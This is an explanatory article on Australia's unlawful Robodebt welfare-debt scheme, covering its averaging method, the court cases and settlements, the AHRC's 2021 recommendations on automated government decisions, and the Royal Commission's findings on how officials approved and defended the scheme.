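# The Australian Human Rights Commission, Robodebt and the Law on Automated Government Decisions

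## How Robodebt calculated debts and why they were unlawful

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to claim welfare debts from hundreds of thousands of people by averaging their yearly income across fortnights. The scheme was largely automated and had no lawful basis. The Australian Human Rights Commission (AHRC), an independent statutory body, was examining government automation while the scheme collapsed, and recommended safeguards in 2021. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and called for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions.

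An administrative decision is one that a government body makes, usually under a statute, and that affects a person's rights or interests. A typical example is a decision that someone owes a welfare debt. Automated decision-making (ADM) means using a computer program to make such a decision or carry out part of it. It need not involve machine learning, and the Robodebt program did little more than divide, compare and subtract. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) uses a narrower definition that excludes programs that only aid an official.

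People can challenge an administrative decision in two main ways. In merits review, a tribunal looks at the facts afresh and can remake the decision. Australia relies on this route more than any other, according to Carney. In judicial review, a court decides only whether the decision was lawful. It can find a decision unlawful because, for example, the statute did not authorise it or the official used a power improperly (Jobberns and Guihot, 2024, *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*).

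### From tax record to debt notice

Since July 2010 the income tests for Australian benefits have applied to each fortnight separately, so a person with irregular shifts may be entitled to a different amount every two weeks. Recipients therefore had to report their earnings each fortnight to Centrelink, the welfare payments service of what was then the Department of Human Services. But employers told the Australian Taxation Office what they had paid each worker over a financial year, and Robodebt compared the two records. Justice Murphy (2021) gives the fullest judicial account of how it did so in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judgment approving the first class action settlement.

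A computer compared the income on a person's tax record with the income they had reported. The government first targeted 866,857 possible overpayments from the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13, according to a passage of the Royal Commission's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, a small-business association. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system automatically sent the person a letter asking them to confirm or update their income by a set date. The letter warned that the government would otherwise use the tax office figure, which might leave them with a debt.

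The person could answer with payslips or bank statements. Murphy noted that many people found this hard because the letters sometimes concerned work done years earlier. If they sent nothing, or too little to explain the difference, the program treated their fortnightly reports as wrong. It spread the income on the tax record equally across the fortnights, recalculated the benefit for each one and added up the differences. A second letter then stated the debt and mentioned the right to merits review. If the person did not pay, the government could take money from their tax refund or bank account, cut their future benefits or go to court. It could also add a penalty, and it used private debt collectors.

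Data matching was in use before Robodebt. Staff selected some of the mismatched files and reviewed them by hand, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). They could ask employers for pay records, work that Robodebt shifted to recipients.

*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a staff guide from Services Australia, the department's successor agency, lists four versions of the scheme, starting with a pilot in early 2015. Under the PAYG Manual Intervention Process ("PAYG" is pay-as-you-go, the system by which employers withhold income tax), a computer found the mismatches and staff still worked on the cases. Online Compliance Intervention, in full use from September 2016, automated parts of that manual work, as iTnews' *Ombudsman finds DHS 'deficient' in Centrelink data matching* reported. Recipients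 had to explain the mismatch on a website. If they did not, the program could calculate the debt and issue the notice without an official looking at the file.

*Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017), a paper by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, notes that the formula was the same as before but the information used in it had changed. Without payslips, even a correct formula could give the wrong answer.

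After heavy public criticism, the department paused the online system in January 2017 to fix problems recipients had encountered. In April, the Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating consistently with legislation, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled that investigation. The scheme continued as Employment Income Confirmation from 2017 and as Check and Update Past Income from 2018. These versions changed how the department contacted people and collected their answers, but it still fell back on averaging when nobody had explained a difference.

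### What averaging does to uneven earnings

This hypothetical example uses a simplified income test. A person earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on a benefit, correctly reporting no income. The first A$100 of income in a fortnight does not affect the benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
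|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct cut to the benefit | no benefit paid | A$0 |
| Cut if averaged income is used | no benefit paid | A$450 |

Averaging divides A$26,000 by 26 and so assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those without work. The benefit for each fortnight it was paid is then cut by (A$1,000 − A$100) × 0.5, or A$450. Over 13 fortnights, this produces a debt of A$5,850 (provided the benefit was worth at least A$450 a fortnight), when the true debt is nil.

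In the example, the tax record wrongly shows the job as lasting all year. Murphy describes the program as spreading income over "the relevant period of employment", so with the right dates it would have assigned A$2,000 to each working fortnight and nothing to later ones, and would not have produced a false debt. Correct dates would not prevent false debts for a casual worker whose hours rise and fall within one long job.

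Averaging gives the right answer when earnings are steady. Suppose someone earns A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights but reports only A$600 in each of the 13 on benefit. The average matches their actual earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight. Centrelink cut the benefit by A$250 a fortnight when it should have cut it by A$450, so the A$2,600 debt is real. Averaging can also err in the recipient's favour. If the person in the table had claimed the benefit while working and hidden the A$2,000 wage, averaging would have counted only half of it.

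So the method depends on whether the person's income was constant, which the annual figure cannot show. Murphy thought it should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials that many people on benefits have casual, part-time or intermittent work. Carney adds that data the departments already held contradicted the assumption of stable income.

### Two legal questions

The Australian Parliament allowed computers to make social security decisions long before Robodebt. Under section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the Secretary, the head of the department, may arrange to use computer programs under the Secretary's control for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions under social security law. The law then treats a decision by the program as the Secretary's own.

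Parliament added the section in 2001, through a bill that amended several statutes at once. The explanatory memorandum gave the example of a program that would automatically deduct money from a person's payments to reduce an existing debt. The section's wording is much broader. Jobberns and Guihot point out that it covers every kind of decision, including those that call for discretion, whereas the Administrative Review Council, a government advisory body, had recommended in 2004 that computers make final decisions only where no discretion is involved. Jobberns and Guihot also counted 35 Commonwealth statutes with provisions that let a computer decide, in fields such as migration, customs, child support and patents, and found that most had passed with little or no debate.

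Section 6A determines who made the decision but does not relax the conditions for making it. Under section 1223 of the Social Security Act 1991, a person owes a debt if they obtained a payment they were not entitled to, and entitlement depended on their income in each fortnight. An official or a program therefore needed evidence of what the person had earned in the relevant fortnights.

Carney identifies three linked faults in the scheme: the department used average income in place of actual income, it made recipients disprove the debt, and it did not meet the required standard of proof. A recipient's silence did not supply the missing proof, because failing to find an old payslip does not show that a person earned the average. The social services department's lawyers had raised doubts about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began.

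Under the declarations that ended the first class action, a debt decision was invalid if the benefit depended on fortnightly income and the government assumed, solely from averaged tax office data, that the person had earned more than they reported. The government must also have had no evidence that the person was likely to have earned at a constant rate, and no other support for its assumption. With proof of constant pay, as in the steady-earnings example above, an average may be good evidence. The declarations do not mention computers, and a decision would have been equally invalid if an official had divided the same annual figure by 26 on paper. Automation allowed the government to repeat the error at great speed and removed the person who might have noticed it.

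### The tribunal decisions and the Amato case

At the time, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal handled merits review of welfare decisions. Murphy counts about 29 decisions in which it had rejected averaged tax data as a basis for a debt by 30 May 2017, two and a half years before the scheme ended.

The department could give up one debt and keep issuing others by the same method, partly because a tribunal's ruling on merits review replaces only the decision under review and does not bind the department in other people's cases. The department also did not appeal. Murphy observed that an appeal would have let a court definitively settle whether averaging was legal, and that the government could have spared people much hardship by either following the tribunal's rulings or challenging them.

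The rulings were also hard for outsiders to find because they were not published. A recipient or community lawyer preparing a new challenge had little chance of learning that the same argument had already succeeded. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-instance social security decisions, and that the responsible agencies set up systems to bring such cases to senior officials' attention.

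The government changed its position only after court proceedings. Deanna Amato, a client of Victoria Legal Aid, had a debt of A$2,754 that Centrelink had calculated from averaged tax data. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), the letters went to an old address, the government added a penalty fee when she didn't reply, and it seized her tax refund before she knew of the debt. She asked the Federal Court to rule on whether this was lawful.

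The government conceded before the court had to decide a contested case. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, its second-ranking law officer, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security legislation. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on the basis of averaging, and on 27 November 2019 it consented to orders in Amato's favour. The orders stated that the information before the decision-maker was not capable of showing that she owed the debt. The conclusion that she owed it was "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", as quoted in Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*. Here, legal irrationality means that the evidence could not support the conclusion at all, which is a more serious fault than carelessness.

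### Refunds and settlements

The orders in Amato's case dealt with one debt. Six months later, on 29 May 2020, the Minister for Government Services, Stuart Robert, announced refunds for everyone who had repaid a debt based wholly or partly on averaging. The government put the total at A$721 million, for 470,000 debts and 373,000 people. On 1 July it said it would also reduce unpaid debts of this kind to zero. By the time of Murphy's judgment, the figures had grown to about A$751 million recovered from some 381,000 people, and the government had refunded A$707.9 million of that amount.

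A class action had meanwhile begun in November 2019. The government conceded that averaging gave it no legal basis to claim the debts, but still argued that it could keep money from people who had in fact been overpaid. The court never ruled on that argument, because the parties agreed to settle on 16 November 2020, the first day of the trial. The government agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, without admitting liability. It had already promised to return the principal, so the payment was mostly in place of interest. Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. About 202,000 of the 648,000 group members received nothing from it, largely because their debts were based on payslips, bank statements or other information they had supplied.

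The Royal Commission reopened the matter by publishing thousands of documents that the class action's lawyers had not seen. In September 2024 two group members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought to appeal against the 2021 approval. They relied on a new claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were, and that they knew of or disregarded the likely harm. The parties signed a new settlement in September 2025. On 23 June 2026, Justice Beach set aside the 2021 approval and approved the new terms in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

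The government is to pay up to A$548.5 million, on top of the earlier A$112 million. The new amount includes A$475 million for compensation, up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the payments. People from whom the government took money for an averaged debt can generally choose a fixed payment of A$1,750. Those who repaid nothing can get A$1,000 if they show some loss, and either group can ask for an individual assessment instead. The settlement also covers a new group, people who suffered psychiatric illness after a Robodebt materially contributed to the death of someone close to them. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people had registered. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* schedules fixed payments for between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed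 ones from mid-2028.

Press reports often give a single total of A$1.8 billion. *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds* (Jenkins, 2021), for instance, describes a settlement worth that much. The figure is the face value of the cancelled debts, and is close to the A$1.763 billion that, on Murphy's figures, the government unlawfully claimed from about 433,000 people and later withdrew. People had paid only A$751 million of this, and the government had demanded but not collected the remaining A$1.01 billion or so. Compensation is additional to these amounts.

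Other bodies counted differently and reached different totals. Carney, citing the Royal Commission's report, gives 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, with A$1.751 billion to repay or write off. Carney puts the cost at A$2.4 billion after the 2025 settlement. That figure matches the sum of the A$1.751 billion and both settlements, so it also combines cancelled debts with money paid out.

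## What the AHRC recommended in 2021, tested against Robodebt

Edward Santow, then Australia's Human Rights Commissioner, led the AHRC's Human Rights and Technology project. Over three years it consulted government, companies, community groups and the public on decisions made with artificial intelligence (AI) and on access to digital technology for people with disability. The AHRC published a discussion paper in December 2019, the month after the government consented to the orders in Amato's case.

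The discussion paper described community concern about Centrelink's automated debt recovery as "emblematic of broader concerns" about how governments and companies use new technology, according to iTnews' *Human Rights Commission wants moratorium on expanding facial recognition*. At the launch, Santow said the past year had brought troubling examples of technology being "beta tested" on vulnerable people. The AHRC's press release, *Commission calls for ethical AI* (2019), does not name Robodebt. Santow explicitly applied the phrase to Robodebt after leaving the AHRC, according to InnovationAus' *Robodebt was technology ‘beta testing’ on most vulnerable citizens*.

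The final report is dated March 2021, but the AHRC released it that May with 38 recommendations, as it announced in *Australians Deserve Technology that Protects Human Rights* (2021).

### How the final report used Robodebt

*Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021) contains its longest discussion of Robodebt in Case Study 1, on AI in social services. The case study describes a program that compared a person's tax record with the income reported to Centrelink, treated any difference as evidence of under-reporting and sent a debt notice. This description leaves out the first letter, which asked the person to explain the difference.

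The main text of the case study does not mention income averaging, although the government had conceded in court, well over a year before the case study appeared, that an averaged figure could not by itself prove a debt. An endnote attributes errors to "an assumption" about income without saying what the assumption was. The case study also reports that a parliamentary inquiry found some of the notices inaccurate, and that Victoria Legal Aid considered the scheme poorly designed and unfair. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that a lawful system had made mistakes in some cases.

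The AHRC referred to Robodebt again in support of two recommendations. Several organisations had told it that the scheme showed why government should consult the public, including vulnerable people and the staff who would run the system, before automating decisions. The AHRC also cited the scheme when arguing that people need reasons for decisions. It pointed to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 advice that the department should write clearer debt letters and give people the information they needed to respond.

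### Whether Robodebt was AI

The AHRC's recommendations apply to "AI-informed decision making", meaning a decision or decision-making process that an AI technology or technique materially assists and that has a legal or similarly significant effect on an individual. Losing a social security benefit is a legal effect. Assistance is usually material if an official relies on an AI-generated data point, but not if the official only types up the decision in a word processor that has AI features.

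The AHRC counted automation as a form of AI, including programs that only apply fixed rules to a set of facts. Its definition applies whether the program or a person makes the final decision. It therefore covers Robodebt's online version. It probably also covers the earlier, partly manual version, because a program found the mismatches.

An obvious objection is that Robodebt was not AI, because the program learned nothing from data. Calling it AI may also suggest that the technology went wrong, when the fault lay in an unlawful policy. The AHRC accepted that the term "AI" can be ambiguous and misleading, but kept it because it is widely used. In *Submission*, their response to the discussion paper, Bennett Moses, Churches and colleagues had asked the AHRC to define the project's scope more clearly.

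It is fair to object that Robodebt's software did not use machine learning. But if the AHRC had limited its safeguards to machine learning, they would not have applied to Robodebt, even though a false debt affects a person in the same way whatever kind of program produced it.

The AHRC did not want its definition written into statute. It argued that the law should generally regulate decisions and their outcomes, whatever technology produces them, with exceptions for especially dangerous uses such as facial recognition in policing. It reasoned that AI has too many uses for one set of rules, that the term is too imprecise for legislation, and that rules tied to one technology could hold back innovation.

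The AHRC thought it would be "problematic" to make legal rights depend on whether a decision involved AI. That is hard to reconcile with its recommended duties to assess systems and notify people, and its proposed right to merits review, which all depend on that distinction. A parliament that enacted them would need to define the systems they covered.

### Assessment before launch

Recommendation 2 was for legislation requiring a human rights impact assessment (HRIA) before any department or agency used an AI-informed system to make administrative decisions. The assessment would include public consultation, focusing on the people most likely to feel the effects, and would address four questions:

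- Does the system comply with Australia's obligations under international human rights law?
- Will it automate any discretionary element of a decision, with reference to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide to automated decision-making and other expert guidance?
- Does it provide for appropriate review by human decision makers?
- Does legislation authorise and govern it?

The AHRC wanted the government to go ahead with a system only if it was sufficiently confident that the system would not breach human rights. A few organisations objected that public consultation would take too much time and money. Some others preferred a cost-benefit analysis, but most wanted a specific human rights assessment, and the AHRC agreed with the majority.

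The second question concerns decisions in which the law leaves an official some choice. Justice Melissa Perry, whom the AHRC quoted, warned that such choices can involve "complex and subtle questions" that a program cannot resolve. She also feared that governments would replace discretion with fixed rules just to make decisions easier to automate. By contrast, Robert French, a former chief justice, observed that a machine learning system can exercise "a kind of discretionary function". The Ombudsman's guide advised that an agency's authority to automate decisions without human judgement is beyond doubt only if legislation specifically provides it.

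### Notification and audit

Recommendation 3 called for legislation requiring the government to notify anyone affected when it materially used AI in making an administrative decision, and to tell them how to challenge the decision. Some organisations were concerned about the cost of sending so many notices. Supporters replied that the cost should not rule out the idea, and that some areas, such as healthcare, already had notification duties. An industry group warned of "notice fatigue" if people received only standard wording, but the requirement to explain how to challenge a decision partly addresses that concern.

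The AHRC supported its case with a poll of 1,058 adults that it commissioned in July 2020. Of these, 85% thought it important to know that a government decision about them was automated, 88% to receive reasons and 87% to have a right of appeal. These figures combine "very important" with a milder answer (59% thought notification very important). Respondents did not have to weigh the safeguards against their cost. A larger survey by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner raised cost for one safeguard, finding that 82% wanted a right to human review of AI decisions even if it cost the organisation money.

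In Recommendation 4, the AHRC called for an independent expert body to audit how government agencies, and others acting for them, were using or planning to use AI-informed decision making. It wanted the results published, including details of how agencies tested and monitored their systems. Microsoft objected that the audit would be a major undertaking and said the government should concentrate on improving agencies' ability to manage the risks. Other organisations thought continued monitoring after launch mattered just as much.

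### Reasons

Three recommendations deal with explaining decisions:

- **Recommendation 5:** the government should not make an administrative decision, with or without AI, if the decision maker cannot generate reasons or a technical explanation for the person affected.
- **Recommendation 6:** where a person has a legal right to reasons, the law should make clear that this right applies however the government makes the decision. The person should also be entitled to a technical explanation that an expert could check, within a reasonable time of a valid request.
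- **Recommendation 7:** an expert body should write guidance for government and other organisations on how to produce such reasons and explanations.

Recommendation 6 was to amend section 25D of the Acts Interpretation Act 1901, and other relevant laws, to state that "decision" includes one made using automation or other AI. When another statute requires written reasons for a decision, section 25D requires those reasons to set out the findings on important questions of fact and refer to the evidence for them. The amendment would not create a right to reasons where none exists, and Australian common law imposes no general duty to give them.

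Technology companies and the Australian Academy of Science warned that a ban on unexplained decisions could hold back innovation. Others said that a technical explanation might reveal confidential information or be of little use to a layperson. The AHRC replied that technical difficulty does not excuse a government from basic accountability. It thought ordinary reasons would be enough in most cases, but that a technical explanation should be available when someone needed to check whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

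### Merits review and the Pintarich case

In Recommendation 8, the AHRC called for legislation to ensure a right to merits review of any AI-informed administrative decision, generally before an independent tribunal. Many administrative decisions already carried this right, so the change would affect only those that did not. The AHRC would allow rare exceptions, for example on national security grounds.

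Some organisations, including the Commonwealth Bank and the Actuaries Institute, pointed out that human intervention can increase errors. The AHRC acknowledged that a reviewer who does not understand a system may provide only the illusion of oversight. It called for reviewers with suitable expertise and systems designed so that people can properly examine them.

A separate problem for judicial review was whether a computer's output counts as a "decision". In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer and the tax office disagreed about the effect of a letter that an official had generated with a computer program. Most of the judges held that the letter was not a decision the court could review under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977. They reasoned that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of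 it. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal meaning of "decision" must take account of decisions made without human thought.

The case could leave people unable to rely on an automated letter or challenge it under that Act. The AHRC thought that reform "may be necessary in future" but did not recommend a specific change to the judicial review statute. The Human Technology Institute's *Use of ADM by Government* (2025) was still calling for such a change. The problem was less serious for Robodebt, because section 6A already treated the program's decisions as the Secretary's own.

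### An AI Safety Commissioner

The AHRC wanted a new independent office, an AI Safety Commissioner, to support these safeguards. Under recommendation 22 of *Human Rights and Technology Final Report • Summary* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021), the commissioner would help existing regulators build technical skills, monitor and investigate trends in the use of AI, advise policy makers, and issue guidance to government and business.

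The law firm Gilbert + Tobin noted in *Human rights meet artificial intelligence* that the office would also have some powers to investigate or audit particular systems. The firm argued that the office's name and focus on safety could entrench public distrust of AI, and preferred a British body that also promoted innovation. The AHRC held that the national digital strategy should deal with innovation separately.

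### Would these safeguards have stopped Robodebt?

The AHRC did not test its recommendations against Robodebt in detail, so the assessment below is analysis, not an official finding. It assumes that every recommendation was in force before the pilot began in early 2015.

| Recommendation | Could it have exposed the false assumption before launch? | Could it have helped a person with a debt? | Was there already something similar? |
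|---|---|---|---|
| 2: HRIA | Yes, if done honestly | Only by stopping or changing the scheme | Internal legal advice |
| 3: notification | No | A little | Letters mentioned merits review |
| 4: audit | Yes, if it examined the method in time | Indirectly | The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation |
| 5: no decision without reasons | Unlikely | Unlikely | No general ban |
| 6 and 7: reasons and guidance | Unlikely | Yes | A right to reasons for many decisions |
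| 8: merits review | No | Yes | Yes |
| 22: AI Safety Commissioner | Possibly | Indirectly | No dedicated office |

The HRIA had the best chance of preventing the harm, but much would have depended on how carefully the department answered the four questions. It could have answered the one on legal authority simply by citing section 6A. A careful assessor would also have asked what the law required as proof of a debt, and found that it required evidence of income in each fortnight. The question about international law raises the same issue, since the United Nations committee on economic and social rights has concluded that any cut to benefits must have reasonable grounds and a basis in national law.

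The other two questions would probably not have revealed a problem. Whether a person was overpaid is a matter of fact and law, so the program was not automating a discretion. The scheme also offered human review, at least formally. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) presents the scheme as a warning against replacing human oversight and judgement. But more human checks would have helped only if the officials doing them were free to reject an averaged figure.

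Public consultation would have made the false assumption harder to miss. Casual workers, welfare advocates and Centrelink staff could have explained that many recipients' earnings change from fortnight to fortnight. But the department would have had to describe its method openly, because a consultation on "improved data matching" might have revealed nothing.

A trial on old cases would have been even more direct. The department could have taken files with complete payslips, calculated each debt from the averaged income, and compared the result with the correct debt. The AHRC mentioned "planning, testing, monitoring and evaluation" when summarising its proposal, but recommendation 2 does not specify a test for accuracy.

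Recommendation 2 also does not specify who should carry out the HRIA, or require anyone outside the agency to approve it. Another recommendation, mainly about tools for private companies, includes a public register of completed HRIAs but does not make clear whether the government's own would be listed. Lawyers in the social services department had already raised doubts in 2014. A compulsory assessment would have put the issue on record, but with no outside approval required, officials determined to proceed might have written a favourable one.

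An independent audit could have overcome that problem by giving outsiders access to the formula and the legal advice. Such a check can still fail, as it did when a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation. An auditor would have needed the power to obtain documents directly, and enough legal expertise to check whether the calculation proved a debt as well as whether the software worked as designed. UTS (2023) attributes the scheme's long survival to failures of internal and external accountability.

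Notification would have helped much less. People told that a computer had calculated their debt would still not have known that it had spread their income evenly across the fortnights. The second letter already mentioned merits review, and a notice does not help someone who, like Amato, never receives it.

Recommendation 5, the ban on unexplained decisions, addresses the different danger of complex systems whose results nobody can explain. Robodebt's method was simple enough to describe in a sentence, so the department could have met the recommendation and continued to issue unlawful debts.

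Proper reasons would have helped individuals a good deal. In the earlier example, a person earned A$26,000 in half a year and then went on a benefit. A statement under section 25D would have had to give the finding that they earned A$1,000 every fortnight and the evidence for it, which was one annual figure. The person would have seen at once that the finding was false, and a lawyer would have seen that the evidence could not support it. According to UTS, the actual letters did not explain the basis of the debts.

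But people were already entitled to reasons for most decisions that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal could review. Recommendation 6 would have confirmed this for automated decisions and added the technical explanation, but people would still have had to request it. Those who did not suspect an error, or who were too frightened or busy to ask, would have gained nothing. A duty to put the findings and evidence in every debt letter would have reached far more people.

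Merits review is the clearest example of an existing safeguard that failed to stop the scheme. It helped the individuals whose debts the tribunal rejected, but the department kept using averaging in other cases. Recommendation 8 would not have changed this, because it does not require departments either to apply a tribunal's reasoning to similar cases or to appeal against it.

Recommendations 2 to 8 also do not directly address the burden of proof. Robodebt raised debts against people because they could not disprove them, and it could still have done so if people had been fully notified of each decision and given an explanation. Allens Hub (2023), a technology law centre, told the Royal Commission that the burden should clearly lie with the body making the decision. The Human Technology Institute argued that automated systems should not reverse the burden.

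An AI Safety Commissioner might have spotted the problem while advising the department or conducting the audit, and would have had less reason than the department to overlook it. But Recommendation 22 does not give the commissioner power to halt a system, so the government could have rejected the advice.

### The government's response

The government did not respond to the final report for at least its first two years. Biometric Update's *Australian commission calls for human rights law to curb AI bias* reported in March 2023 that a response was still outstanding, and Brookes' *National rights law needed to reduce AI risk* also said the report had never received one. The government appears not to have formally responded by December 2026, although iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that it had by then moved to regulate automated decisions through work led by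 the Attorney-General.

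## What the Royal Commission found and recommended

The government elected in 2022 established the Royal Commission on 18 August that year. Its remit covered how and why the scheme began, who was responsible, how the government had handled risks, complaints and legal challenges, the use of private debt collectors, and the human and economic effects. Holmes delivered the report on 7 July 2023, and a corrected edition followed four days later.

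The report is more than 990 pages long and draws on 115 witnesses and over 958,000 government documents, according to the official release reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred individuals for possible civil or criminal action. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, one of the bodies that received referrals, has since published the findings of its investigation, Operation Myrtleford.

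Sources differ on whether Holmes made 56 or 57 recommendations. The list published by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme contains 57, of which 56 are numbered. The unnumbered one, from the closing observations, is to repeal section 34 of the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts Cabinet documents from release. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) counts 56 recommendations and one "closing observation". The government accepted all 56, some only in principle, and declined to repeal section 34.

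### How the scheme was approved

The Department of Human Services ran Centrelink and devised the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for social security policy and law. In June 2014 compliance staff at Human Services proposed wider use of averaging and wrote that legislation was no barrier. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the staff had completely misunderstood the section they relied on, which allows averaging only in specific circumstances.

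Later that year, Social Services' lawyers advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation. Human Services also had evidence that the method was inaccurate. Its 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount. That figure does not show how large the differences were, but such a comparison could have stopped the scheme before launch.

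In January 2015 a Social Services official again advised strongly against the plan. Human Services responded by removing words such as "averaging" and "smoothing" from a draft briefing for Scott Morrison, then the Minister for Social Services. The version Morrison signed on 20 February still said the plan needed new legislation, but did not make it obvious that averaging was the reason.

The proposal that went to the Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee on 25 March did not mention averaging or the need for legislation. It said there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". Holmes found that this was likely to mislead ministers who did not know the background, and that one Human Services manager had set out to mislead the Cabinet. Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department, said that failing to correct the proposal was an oversight, but Holmes concluded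 that Campbell knew it was misleading and chose to stay silent.

Holmes also found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the department's legal position had apparently changed. But she could not conclude that two other officials involved in rewording the proposal had intended to mislead anyone.

Human Services piloted the manual process on 2,600 people in May and June 2015. About 60% did not respond, far more than assumed in the budget process, which meant the scheme would often use averaging. Staff drafted a briefing on the results for Campbell but never sent it.

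### Why it continued

Holmes found that the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty became apparent" at the beginning of 2017. Most of the people affected were reviewed after that. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet counts 220,439 reviews under the online system before 2017 and 928,751 under the two versions that followed.

That January, the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging, which the department had never obtained. Holmes found that Campbell told staff to stop work on the request because she was concerned the Ombudsman might discover that the scheme was unlawful.

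Social Services also misled the Ombudsman. It obtained a new internal advice defending averaging as a "last resort". Holmes found that this advice was wrong and that the investigation had probably prompted it. When the Ombudsman's office asked for the legal basis of the scheme, the department withheld its 2014 advice. Human Services then gave investigators the briefing Morrison had signed, and they asked Social Services about the briefing's reference to legislation. Social Services sent both advices, but falsely claimed that Human Services had changed the process to meet its concerns.

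The Ombudsman had the unfavourable advice before publishing its April 2017 report, but gave substantial weight to a written assurance from the head of Social Services that the scheme was lawful. Both departments later cited the report to defend the scheme. In March 2019 the Ombudsman removed a section on legality from a follow-up report after the new head of Human Services wrote that the legal position was "not uncertain".

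The departments also avoided advice from outside government. In 2017 the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers had almost finished a report on the scheme's deficiencies. Holmes found that Campbell then decided it should not be delivered. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services draft advice on the legality of averaging. The department paid the bill but never had the advice finalised, and the scheme continued for more than a year.

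These findings are a reason for caution about any new oversight body. Carney notes that the Ombudsman already had strong powers but did not use them, because of what the Royal Commission described as a culture of "keeping in with government". Holmes recommended giving the Ombudsman stronger powers to obtain information and imposing a legal duty on officials to assist it, but Carney doubts that extra powers will be enough.

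### Effects on recipients

Recipients described distress, shame and financial hardship after the government wrongly accused them of owing money. Ministers worsened the stigma by failing to distinguish between fraud, which was rare, and accidental overpayment. Human Services marked some people's files to show that they were vulnerable, but Holmes called this "a hopelessly inadequate means of protecting that cohort". Some markers, including those for released prisoners and people with significant caring responsibilities, did not count in the scheme's reviews.

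The mothers of two young men who had died by suicide gave evidence. The Royal Commission knew of another death that appeared to have resulted from a letter sent under the scheme in 2017, and was confident there had been others. Services Australia could not say how many, and Holmes accepted that reliable figures would be hard to collect.

The scheme also made a net loss of about A$565 million, not counting the later class action settlement. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22, but the estimated saving was A$406 million. Running, suspending and winding back the scheme cost about A$971 million.

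### What automation added to the harm

In chapter 17, on automated decision-making, Holmes concluded that the initial automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did".

Automation increased the scale of debt-raising. Carney contrasts 20,000 debts a year raised by people with 20,000 a week under Robodebt. The weekly figure cannot have been the normal rate for debts, because at that rate the scheme would have reached its total of 794,000 in about 40 weeks. It may be a peak or a count of cases opened. Either way, the department could send out demands much faster than recipients could challenge them.

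iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reported that Holmes also described the program as "extremely rigid", because the coded rules stayed in place until someone changed them. The department gradually removed people from the process, according to IAPP's *Privacy insights from Australian Royal Commission's Robodebt investigation*. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the report's finding that nobody then reviewed debts based on incorrect or wrongly applied data. Holmes found the process that recipients had to deal with "impenetrable" at times.

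Other findings in the report suggest that removing people from the process was not the only problem. The manual version that began in July 2015 had already sharply increased the use of averaging. In 2017 Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, restored a manual step before the program could calculate a debt by averaging. But the department still used averaging for about 52% to 66% of debts in the financial years from 2017–18 to 2019–20.

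Holmes also criticised the law on automation. Parliament had amended many statutes separately to allow automated decisions, without setting standards for which decisions were suitable or how people could understand and challenge them. She called this "patching over problems". She thought oversight was needed as well as individual review, which "could make no impression" on a failure of this size. She warned that more complex AI could do even greater damage because it works quickly and its faults are harder to trace.

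The chapter refers to the Ombudsman's 2017 report and, through that report, to the Administrative Review Council's 2004 principles of lawfulness, fairness, rationality, transparency and efficiency. The Attorney-General's Department reports that a strong theme in the submissions was that governments must not sacrifice the rule of law for efficient automation, but it does not name the experts who raised it.

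Bennett Moses and colleagues were among those who wrote to the Royal Commission about automation, in a joint submission from the Australasian Society for Computers and Law and the Allens Hub. Joel Townsend of Monash Law Clinics contributed to another submission. He told LSJ, a legal magazine, that the government had not designed the system with the people most affected in mind.

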